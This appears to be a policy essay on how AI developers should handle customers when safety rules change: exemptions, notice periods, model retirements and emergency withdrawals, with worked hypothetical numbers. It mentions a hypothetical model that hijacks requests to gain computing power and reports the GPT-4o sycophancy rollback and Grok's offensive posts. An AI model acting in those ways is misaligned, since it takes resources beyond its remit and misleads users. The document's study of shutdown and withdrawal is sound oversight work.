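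At least one of them seems to have kept the service for another two months. On 4 November, ByteDance told users of its coding tool Trae that Claude was no longer available. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) links this to Anthropic's rule, but the email cited only "service adjustments", according to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025). Anthropic may have given ByteDance the two months or taken that long to enforce the rule, or ByteDance may have dropped Claude for its own reasons. In 2026, ByteDance and Ant Financial were still reaching Anthropic's coding tool through cloud services, overseas subsidiaries or VPNs, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. If a developer enforces a ban loosely, customers who are willing to evade it keep their access even though the ban has no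 exemptions.

The argument for immediate effect is good when a customer could do most of the damage during the transition. A company that wants to train a rival model on Claude's answers would use any notice period to collect them. But the rule also covers a Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore that uses Claude to translate dialogue and has no military ties. The studio relied on the old terms as innocently as the software company did. Anthropic could have offered such customers a few weeks of capped usage, or at least a refund of unused fees, without giving up much protection.

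### How the EU treats systems already on the market

Legislators face the same choice when they regulate products already on sale. Article 111 of the EU AI Act applies several of the options to older AI systems, depending on the kind of system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article in July 2026.

High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, get a nearly permanent exemption if they are already on the market when the main requirements begin. That date is 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The exemption ends if a system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but others have no final deadline. Before the amendment, the cut-off was 2 August 2026, as the earlier text on SpringLex shows. By delaying the requirements, legislators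 also exempted more than a year's worth of additional systems.

The exemption applies to the product, so new buyers can benefit from it too. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. An AI developer that copied this approach would let new customers buy an older, unsafe model because an existing customer already had it. New customers have not yet relied on the model, so reliance cannot justify selling it to them.

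The amending regulation justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. These are good reasons to postpone the requirements until the standards exist, but not to exempt older systems after that. The better argument for an exemption is that a manufacturer might have to pay to redesign and recertify a machine it has sold unchanged for years. A developer that hosts its own model can usually update it for everyone at once, so it needs the exemption less.

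Exempting unchanged designs also gives providers a reason not to improve them. American air pollution law has long set stricter standards for new and modified plants than for existing ones. The economist Robert Stavins argued in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) that such rules keep old plants running longer and can make pollution worse. A provider of hiring software might likewise postpone fixing biased results if the fix would count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act.

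Article 111 sets fixed deadlines for other systems. General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Providers whose systems generated synthetic text, images, audio or video before 2 August 2026 had four more months to start marking the output. Legislators chose that period to let providers adapt without disrupting the market.

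None of these exemptions protects a system from the Act's outright prohibitions. The July amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider that does not intend its system for this use is still in breach if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, regardless of when the system first went on sale. All providers, old and new, got about four months' warning, and none may continue to offer a prohibited system. The regulation describes the resulting harm as severe, potentially lasting and possible at scale. That harm also falls on people who did not choose the system, so the provider's investment in an older product is a very weak reason for an exemption.

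### Changing the commitment instead

A developer can also end the conflict by changing the rule, and sometimes it should. If the March rule accidentally forbids automatic approvals as well as refusals, the developer can narrow it to refusals without exposing any patient to more harm. The developer can check its reasons by asking whether it would have written the narrower rule if no current customer were in breach. If not, it is shaping its safety policy to fit its existing contracts.

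Weakening a rule usually does more damage than exempting a few customers from it, because the weaker rule also covers all future customers. But if the developer announces and explains the change, weakening the rule is at least more honest than a secret exemption, which leaves the public relying on a rule that the developer isn't applying to every customer.

Google removed its 2018 pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, its post explaining the new principles, Google cited AI's widespread use and global competition over the technology, and argued that democracies should lead in AI development. The post does not mention the pledge or any existing contract. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, claimed to have warned for years that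 military contracts would shift Google's policy. The timing is compatible with that claim, but there is no public evidence that an existing deal caused the change.

The removal made later deals easier to sign. In 2026, Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called shameful. Turner wrote that Google could not veto uses of its AI and had agreed to modify safety filters at the government's request, according to Fortune (2026). Employees could have asked whether the deal broke a public promise if the 2018 principles had still been in place, but by 2026 they had to object on other grounds.

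The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

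Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for changing its safety policy. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy*). Three days after the change, Anthropic faced a Pentagon deadline to relax its limits on military use or risk losing a contract. A spokesperson said the two matters were unrelated, and the timing alone does not prove otherwise.

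Anthropic explained its change much more fully than Google did and, by its own account, acted before reaching the higher levels, so it was avoiding a future conflict rather than excusing a model already in breach. Kaplan's argument has some force, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue. The new policy also adds regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, with outside review in some circumstances. But people who trusted the old pledge were counting on Anthropic to keep it precisely when doing so would hurt its business. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but any company has that freedom, and outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to it as they could to a promise.

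### How long an exemption can last

The main argument for exempting a customer is what it would cost that customer to change, and the main argument against is the harm to other people, which continues every month. A rough calculation for the claims case compares the two. Suppose clinicians would overturn 2% of the 5,000 monthly refusals, so that the service wrongly refuses 100 patients a month, and that adding a review step would cost the software company $180,000.

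The rebuild costs $1,800 for each wrongful refusal it prevents if the order has one month left, but only $100 if it has 18 months left, because the company pays for the rebuild once and the benefit grows every month. Clinicians' wages add $750 per wrongful refusal in both cases, bringing the totals to $2,550 and $850. The argument for letting an order run therefore weakens as its remaining term grows. Customers tend to believe the opposite, because they negotiated a long term to avoid changes. That is a good reason to compensate them, but compensation does not help the additional patients affected during a longer term.

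Whether $850 is too much to spend depends on how severe the harm would be. It is a small amount for preventing the wrongful refusal of a cancer drug, but far too much for making sure that a newsletter carries an AI label. The developer should require human review of claims for urgent treatment from the first day, even if it allows a few weeks for routine claims while the company rebuilds its product.

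Who bears the harm also matters. Suppose a new rule forbids relying on the model for investment decisions because its forecasts are poor, and an existing customer wants to keep using it to invest its own money. The developer could reasonably warn the customer and let it continue until the contract ends, because the customer knows the risk and can stop at any time. If the customer manages other people's pensions, that reasoning fails, because the pensioners probably don't know the model exists. The same applies to the patients in the claims case and the people whose faces Microsoft's customers analysed.

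On this test, Google's decision to keep working on Maven for nine more months is defensible only if the work fell outside its weapons ban. If any of the work directly helped to injure people, the harm was grave and fell on people with no say in the contract. Google should then have stopped that part in June 2018, though it could still have finished the rest.

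## How much notice is owed, and to whom?

A developer that decides to end a deployment must choose a notice period, the time between telling those affected and ending the service. Longer notice gives the hospital more time to replace its record summaries, but it also means the claims service can wrongly refuse patients for longer. Anthropic and Microsoft promise at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and the best available study suggests that most affected software doesn't change in that time. A developer should usually give several months' notice if it can restrict the harmful use immediately, and often much less if it can't.

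### Weighing delay against disruption

In a simple model, the rejected use does harm h each day, and ending the service after n days of notice causes disruption harm D(n), which falls as n grows. The best notice period minimises h·n + D(n). At that point, another day of the rejected use does as much harm as another day of preparation prevents.

The following numbers for the claims case are hypothetical. The service wrongly refuses 100 patients a month, as before. Suppose the developer has to close the whole account, and that closing it without notice would delay claims and cause mistakes on the hospital's wards, doing as much harm as 600 wrongful refusals. Suppose also that every 30 days of notice halves this harm. The table measures all harm in wrongful refusals.

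| Notice | Harm from continued use | Disruption harm | Total | Total with an interim restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 30 days | 100 | 300 | 400 | 325 |
| 60 days | 200 | 150 | 350 | 200 |
| 90 days | 300 | 75 | 375 | 150 |
| 120 days | 400 | 38 | 438 | 138 |
| 150 days | 500 | 19 | 519 | 144 |

Without a restriction, the best notice period is about 60 days. Going from 30 to 60 days adds 100 wrongful refusals but prevents disruption equivalent to 150. Another 30 days would add 100 more refusals but prevent disruption equivalent to only 75. If the service wrongly refused more than about 416 patients a month, any notice would do more harm than good.

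For the last column, suppose the developer requires a clinician to review refusals of urgent treatment from the first day, which cuts wrongful refusals to 25 a month. The best notice period then doubles to about 120 days, and the total harm falls from 350 to 138. With this disruption curve, each halving of h adds 30 days to the best notice period. The figures leave out the cost of the reviews, which the software company would bear. If a restriction removed the harm completely, the developer would have no reason to end the service.

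The calculation offsets harm to some people against harm to others, and BSR reads the Guiding Principles as ruling this out. The developer should therefore stop the gravest harms first and use the calculation only for the remaining harms.

Another assumption in the model is that customers start preparing as soon as they receive notice. If they do nothing for the first 60 days and disruption starts to fall only after that, 60 days is the worst of the three options, with a total of 800, against 600 with no notice and 550 with 120 days. The right period therefore depends heavily on how customers use the time.

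### What happens when a model retires

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved software away from retired models. The search covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits, or recorded code changes. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

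In the raw data, 72% of those 3,933 changes came after the shutdown date. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 matched commits and judged 62% to be real migrations, with more false matches before shutdown than after. Correcting for the false matches raised the estimated share of late migrations to 82% (95% confidence interval, 79% to 84%). The median change came 39 days after shutdown. Popular projects migrated no earlier than obscure ones, and projects that had been through an earlier retirement were just as likely to be late for the next.

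The researchers classed 40% of genuine late migrations as repairs to running software and 45% as planned changes with no reported failure. In 8% of genuine migrations, the software had masked the error. One program for identifying animal breeds, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A similar failure in the hospital's summaries could mislead doctors for weeks.

Migrations tended to happen earlier when providers gave longer notice. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days for the retirements in the study, and 89% of migrations from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building AI assistants, and about 13% of migrations from it were late. Breakage occurred in 63% of late migrations from Anthropic's models, compared with 29% for Google's and 19% for OpenAI's.

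Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a late migration to the logarithm of the notice period. The coefficient was −1.36, so doubling the notice multiplies the odds by about 0.39 (2^−1.36). If 89% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, about 76% would be late with 120 days and 55% with 240. The uncorrected data gave a slightly stronger effect. Adding Google, assuming its early shutdown dates amounted to a year's notice, weakened the effect, raising the multiplier to about 0.52.

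This result depends heavily on the Assistants API. Kim compared only 13 retirements by notice length, and the next longest notice was 234 days. Without the Assistants API, the pattern is much less clear. The share of late migrations ranged from 79% to 98% for notices of 60 to 114 days, and from 59% to 97% for notices of 179 to 234 days. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for GPT-4 Vision Preview, an early vision model, and 97% of migrations from it were still late.

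The Assistants API was also unusual because leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, which may have encouraged people to plan. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company had announced in March 2025, five months before the formal notice, that it intended to close the API. The API closed on 26 August 2026, so Kim could observe only about a month of late migrations. In the study as a whole, just 27% of late fixes arrived within a month. If the Assistants API follows that pattern, its late share could eventually exceed a third, which would still be far below 89%.

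The study is also limited to open-source projects whose programmers named the retired model when they recorded the change. Abandoned projects are largely missing because nobody migrated them. A hospital supplier with paying customers may prepare earlier, or may need longer to test a replacement.

More importantly, these were routine retirements, not policy exits, and customers usually had a similar model to move to. Only 8% of migrations with a named destination were to another provider. Kim concludes that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice. That reasoning doesn't apply to a customer whose use the developer has banned, because the same ban covers every newer model from that developer. The customer has to redesign its product or find a supplier with looser rules, and both take longer than changing a model's name.

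The amount of work also varies with the product. The median migration added 6 lines of code for simple applications and 693 for those using a fine-tuned model, one the customer had trained further on its own examples. A single notice period will give customers with simple applications ample time but may be too short for those with fine-tuned models.

### What providers promise now

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Its August 2026 policy still included a sentence promising "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, which the November version omits.

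OpenAI doesn't always meet its own minimum notice period. On 14 October 2026, it announced that versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both generally available models, would shut down in the API on 14 January 2027. Users got only three months' notice, and the company gives no reason on its deprecations page. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". People who use a chatbot directly may get even less time. OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's removal.

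Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. The company gave 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement it announced in 2026. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, typically a year after release. Careful customers can use these dates to plan well ahead, although evidently no one had made such a plan for most of the software in Kim's study.

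Google's release notes for its Gemini API, reprinted in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, show notice periods ranging from 11 days for a preview model to 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google also redirects requests from an old model to a newer one. It announced two such changes on 8 October 2026, the day they took effect, but gave users of Gemini 2.5 Pro 29 days' notice of a similar change.

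Redirecting requests to a successor model can keep a product running even if its owner misses every warning, and it could help a developer replace an unsafe model quickly. But Google warned that some code written for Gemini 2.5 Pro would not work with its successor, and a customer that hasn't tested the new model can't know how it behaves. For ward summaries, an error message may be safer than an untested replacement, because doctors would at least know that something had changed.

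Microsoft, which resells other companies' models alongside its own, sets a retirement date when it launches a model for general use. It normally closes the model to new customers after 12 months and retires it after 18. It emails account owners at least 60 days before retirement and grants no extensions. Like OpenAI, it can shorten the period for safety or compliance reasons.

All these promises concern models. Under the standard contracts described earlier, a new usage policy can take effect after about 30 days, even though a customer may need longer to comply with it than to switch models. A developer that adopts the March rule should base the notice period on the work its customers have to do, and treat the 30 days as a legal minimum.

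### What a useful notice contains

A notice needs a firm date, because a customer who has seen one deadline move has some reason to ignore the next. Google first set the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash for 31 March 2026 and later moved it to 1 June. Kim found that migrations held nearly constant at 23 to 29 a week from February to July, with no rush before either date. After three of Anthropic's retirements, by contrast, weekly fixes jumped to 25 times their earlier level. Kim couldn't tell whether Google's movable date caused the difference or whether fewer of the projects depended on its model.

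The notice should also give the reason, which matters more in a policy exit than in a routine retirement. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post, reproduces an email in which OpenAI told customers it was retiring older models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. That was enough for someone who only had to change a model's name. The software company in the claims case needs to know that the developer objects to refusals without human review, and that the company can keep its account if it adds a clinician. Otherwise, it may spend the whole notice period looking for another supplier.

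Customers need to be able to test any replacement before the old service stops. Microsoft usually names the replacement 90 to 120 days before retirement, arguing that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move. That is reasonable for routine retirements, but a developer withdrawing a service for policy reasons can name an interim replacement and update its advice later. For a banned use, the notice should state plainly that the developer offers no replacement.

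Email alone is a poor way to deliver this information. Some programmers in Kim's study learned of a retirement only when their requests failed, and an email may go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. OpenAI's *List models* documents a field that software can now use to look up a model's shutdown date automatically, which helps customers who think to check.

Oracle also sells access to AI models. According to its *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025), every response from a deprecated model includes the retirement date in a header, a line of data that the customer's software receives with the answer. Kim recommends putting such warnings in API responses. Oracle's customers can also subscribe to reminders, which arrive 90, 60, 30 and 7 days before retirement if they rent dedicated capacity, but only 14 and 7 days before if they pay by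 use.

A shutdown notice in an API's response headers won't reach customers who don't read their logs. In 2020, the code-hosting company GitHub switched off password access to its API for short, scheduled periods before ending that access permanently. People who had missed the emails found out while they could still fix the problem. An AI developer could do the same for routine business software, but it should not cut off a hospital's summaries, even briefly, as a warning.

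### Who hears about it

Developers usually notify their direct customers, but others who rely on a model may hear late or not at all. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, and tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and one of the two Google services that sell Claude set their own retirement schedules. A single company's dates can also conflict. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported that one Google page listed no shutdown date for the model while another gave 20 October 2026.

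Intermediaries vary a lot in how they pass notice on. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make, which sells workflow automation software, passed on the date, the affected models and their replacements, and warned that existing workflows would fail. Pioneer, a reseller, gave three days' notice, from 11 to 14 August 2026, before it dropped several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, according to its *Changelog*. Anthropic still offered all three in December. Pioneer included warnings and a link to the replacement in each response, but three days is too short for almost any organisation to test a new model.

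Each delay in passing on a notice leaves the next organization less time to act. Suppose a developer gives a software company 90 days' notice, the company takes three weeks to tell a hospital that uses its product, and the hospital needs 12 weeks to approve a replacement. The hospital then has 69 days for a process that takes 84. The developer should base the notice period on the important dependent that needs the most time, and add the time it takes for the notice to reach them. Here that means 105 days, or 84 if the developer can notify the hospital on the first day.

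The developer can reach the software company's customers by publishing the notice and sending the company a version written for them. It can also ask the company to confirm by a set date that it has told everyone who relies on the service. A reseller that won't name its customers for privacy reasons can still report how many it has told and which of them provide health care or other essential services.

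Policyholders need a different kind of notice, since they have no software to replace. They need to know that a model refused their claim without human review, and how to request a human review. The developer probably doesn't know who they are, so the insurer has to tell them. The insurer shouldn't wait until the service ends, because a patient may need treatment before then.

### When notice helps the wrong people

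Some customers would use the notice period to do more of what the developer wants to stop. If the marketing agency with the network of fake websites learns that it has 60 days left, it can generate several years' worth of articles and publish them later. The notice then raises the harm per day, so the simple model, which treats h as fixed, gives too long a notice period.

The risk that a customer will stockpile a model's output during a notice period depends on whether that output can be stored for later use. Articles, computer code and training data can be. An insurer that uses a model to deny medical claims could rush through its backlog, but it couldn't stockpile most of its denials because patients haven't filed those claims yet. A developer that cites the risk of stockpiling to justify an abrupt exit should explain what the customer could stockpile.

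One reply is staged disclosure, in which the developer tells different groups at different times. It could restrict the agency's account first and then immediately explain the decision to the agency, while giving honest customers the full notice period. It could also tell the hospital about a planned closure in confidence before announcing it publicly. But such secrets leak, and a developer can be wrong about who is honest. It should have evidence from a customer's past conduct before withholding notice, and give that customer a quick way to contest the decision.

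The developer can also block new uses before ending existing ones. OpenAI did this with self-service fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026, it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July, it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, and they can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying ones. Google similarly blocks new access to models on its cloud platform one month before retiring them.

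None of these freezes followed from a new safety commitment, so they are only analogies. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to past users, citing capacity. It told users that the models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice, but it deprecated two of them on 2 November. A developer that already intends to exit should announce the end date together with the freeze, so that existing customers don't mistake the freeze for a promise of continued service.

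A freeze on new customers doesn't stop existing ones from increasing their usage, so the developer also needs to cap each customer's usage at its level before the announcement. Suppose the agency generates 1,000 fake articles a day and could generate 20 times as many if it hurried. Without a cap, it could produce 1.2 million in 60 days. Even a cap would allow 60,000, so the developer should ban that use on the first day.

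## What changes when the deployed model itself is dangerous?

A developer can cut off the marketing agency's fake websites on the first day because hardly anyone else depends on them. Removing a whole model is harder, as in the earlier example where last year's model failed a new test for help with making biological weapons. The developer should usually restrict the model within hours and move customers to a safer one over the following weeks. If it can't separate the dangerous behaviour from the useful kind, it should shut the model down immediately, even though some people who depend on it will suffer. Developers' safety policies contain detailed rules for releasing models but very few for withdrawing them.

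### Ways to limit a model without closing it

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They described five kinds of measure:

- **Users:** block particular people or groups, or keep only those on an approved list (an allowlist).
- **Rate:** cap the number of requests, end users or applications.
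- **Features:** filter outputs, withdraw fine-tuning, limit how far the model can act alone, or try to train a dangerous ability away.
- **Uses:** ban high-stakes applications, supply a narrower version of the model, or cut its access to tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** take the model off the market, power down its hardware, delete it, or bar its return until an independent reviewer approves.

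All of these require the developer to control access, so they don't work on models whose weights other people have already downloaded.

The right measure depends on where the danger comes from. Very few users want a pathogen design, so a filter on such answers would not affect the hospital's record summaries. A rate cap would do little to prevent pathogen design, because one good answer may be enough. It does help against disinformation, where volume matters. If someone uses the model to design a new pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping safety-critical customers on it and moving everyone else back to the previous model until the developer fixes the problem.

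Their hypothetical cases also show partial measures failing. In one, attackers get past a company's filters faster than it can repair them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but removes the model for everyone because the attackers could break into approved accounts. In another, an automatic limit cuts off all but essential users once more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory. The essential users still get irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests, because the model is hijacking requests to gain computing power. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down. The company won't bring back an earlier model until it has tested that model for the same behaviour.

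### Planning the withdrawal in advance

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages. During preparation, the developer works out how the model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for acting, and decides who can give the order. During monitoring, it repeats dangerous-capability tests on the deployed model, watches the model's inputs and outputs, and collects reports from outside researchers. During execution, it alerts the authorities, contains the danger, starts the customers' fallbacks, and works on the underlying fault. In the follow-up, it tests the repaired model before restoring service, considers refunds, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

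Customers' fallbacks need the most preparation. A safety-critical customer might keep access through an allowlist, return to an older model, switch to ordinary software or have people do the work. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require a fallback plan and developers to contact these customers first in an emergency. They also recommend exceptions to contractual uptime guarantees, which could otherwise push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

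The hospital's fallback is for doctors to read the records themselves. That works if the wards have enough doctors and the records are still easy to search, which the hospital can find out only by trying it. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, similarly lists manual fallback and continuity of service among the requirements for incident response.

O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to resist withdrawals. Pulling a model breaks customers' products, cuts revenue, damages the developer's reputation and may breach contracts. Less careful rivals can pick up the customers, and openly available models may soon have the same dangerous ability. They also expected withdrawals to get harder as more people relied on AI. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before many people relied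 on either.

Later work has repeated much of this advice, but there is less evidence that developers have adopted it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still found incident response poorly suited to the most capable models, and called for tested playbooks on when to revoke access or return to an earlier version. *Beyond Training* (2026) defined a platform "off-switch" as documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform. It found that four vendors partly offered this, but its evidence for OpenAI was the company's ordinary retirement process, which normally takes months. Google came closer because it had specific procedures for revoking access to certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable.

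### What the frameworks require

By late 2025, twelve developers had published policies on severe AI risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of the best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both companies have signed the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The table compares their rules for a model already in use.

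| Framework | Trigger | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None specific to withdrawal; a report every 3–6 months covers all publicly deployed models | Explain whether benefits justify the risks | No deadline for acting on a risk |
| OpenAI | "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected" | Check the evidence and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" | No deadline, but an urgent "fast track" |
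| EU code | The developer finds the risk unacceptable, or foresees that it soon will be | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess | No fixed period for withdrawal |

Anthropic used to promise more. Under its 2023 policy, if a deployed model proved more capable than tests had shown, the company would stop supplying it to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks, and quickly add any safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if temporary measures could not reduce the risk enough, the company would replace the model with a less capable one, but the 2026 rewrite has no such clause.

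Anthropic still commits to delaying "AI development and deployment" when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. "Delay" fits a future release better than a service that thousands of companies already use. The policy also requires extra risk analyses between the regular reports, but only for significantly more capable new models and certain internal ones. If someone discovers a flaw in last year's model, the policy may therefore not require an analysis until the next report, up to six months later, although Anthropic could choose to act sooner.

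OpenAI's framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that may reach a dangerous level of capability and poses risks not addressed in an existing safeguards report. Enabling fine-tuning on an old model could trigger a new assessment. But if OpenAI raised its standard without changing the model, the old report might still cover it, in which case the model would be exempt from the new standard without anyone having decided that it should be. OpenAI has applied the framework firmly before release. *Path to Astra* announced that the company's upcoming model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

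The 2025 framework also put less emphasis on safety drills and more on continuous testing. Testing can find a fault in a model, but a drill shows whether staff can withdraw the model outside working hours without losing track of the hospitals that use it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets EU and California rules, goes a little further. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk "may no longer hold", and has a plan for responding to safety incidents. But the framework's provisions on mitigation and incident response don't require OpenAI to withdraw a model when those conditions occur.

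Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework provided for reviewing a model's safety case (the written argument that its safeguards are adequate) after release, and Google could then update the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's process for handling risks discovered after deployment at 10%. Google had promised to update its risk categories at least annually, but had not described how a newly discovered problem would trigger a deeper assessment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has since added capability levels to track in some areas.

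The EU code is the only one of these that names withdrawal and recall as required responses. But it leaves the developer to write the criteria for acceptable risk, and its fixed deadlines are for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Neither deadline applies when a model fails a test but has not yet hurt anyone. Separately, the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the AI Act, and may first negotiate binding commitments with the provider.

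All these rules concern very large harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A fault that killed ten patients at the hospital would fall outside that definition.

### How fast have developers acted?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that this raised safety concerns. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

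OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users learnt of the problem from other users, chief executive Sam Altman's posts on X, and then two company posts. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the old version and few people had built anything that needed the new one. The case is only an analogy, because OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged flattery and no new commitment caused the rollback. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

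Other consumer products have changed quickly too. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI turned off Grok's replies on X and later explained that a faulty update had been live for 16 hours. In January 2026, after users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, X first limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. This was the wrong restriction, because subscribers could still make the images. Within a week, X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes that also applied to subscribers.

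Google made a narrower withdrawal in November 2025, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that its Gemma model had invented a rape allegation against her. Within days of the complaint, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could chat with it, but kept it available to programmers through the API. Google argued that Gemma was intended for developers and that people were asking it factual questions instead. The restriction kept developers' products running, but Gemma could still produce false allegations in them.

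None of these cases involved a developer abruptly withdrawing a model from hospitals or other essential services because it failed a new standard. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected business customers, but a government ordered it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused its most capable models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then restored each task after checking it. It also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's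 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The 30-minute rule is a good template for customer services because it responds to uncertainty by pausing the system instead of delaying action further. Developers would need to adapt it, since stopping a hospital's software may harm patients, while stopping an experiment harms almost nobody. For a deployed model, the automatic response after 30 minutes could be a filter or an allowlist, with a full shutdown only if that fails.

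### The same flaw in a chatbot and a triage tool

Suppose an updated model agrees too readily with users' suggestions, as GPT-4o did. A man tells a chatbot running the model that his chest pain is probably heartburn, and it reassures him. In an emergency department, a nurse enters the same guess into a triage tool that uses the model to rank patients by urgency, and the tool puts the man near the bottom of the list.

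The developer should restore the chatbot's previous version that day. Users would lose a few improvements, but nobody would have to retrain staff. A filter for medical questions would take longer to build and miss people who never mention a symptom directly. If no earlier version were safe, the developer could have the chatbot send anyone with chest pain to emergency services until the model is repaired.

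In this hypothetical example, a hospital has rebuilt its work around a flawed triage tool and needs 30 days to test a replacement. The flaw leads the tool to rate two patients a day as less urgent than they are. If the hospital shuts the tool off overnight, nurses who are out of practice at manual triage will make the same mistake with six patients a day. Over 30 days, leaving the tool unchanged causes 60 dangerous mistakes and shutting it off causes 180.

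Restricting the tool works better than either. The software supplier can stop passing the nurse's guess to the model, and the hospital can have a second nurse check every chest-pain patient the tool rates as non-urgent. If this reduces the mistakes to one every two days, the total is 15. The developer can't make these changes alone, so it needs the supplier's emergency contact before anything goes wrong.

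If the hospital practised manual triage regularly, it might make only one mistake a day without the tool, or 30 over the month. Shutting the tool down would then lead to half as many mistakes as leaving it alone, though still more than restricting it. Shutdown also makes more sense if the flaw is worse. If the tool rated eight patients a day too low and no restriction helped, the hospital would be safer without it even if its nurses hadn't practised manual triage.

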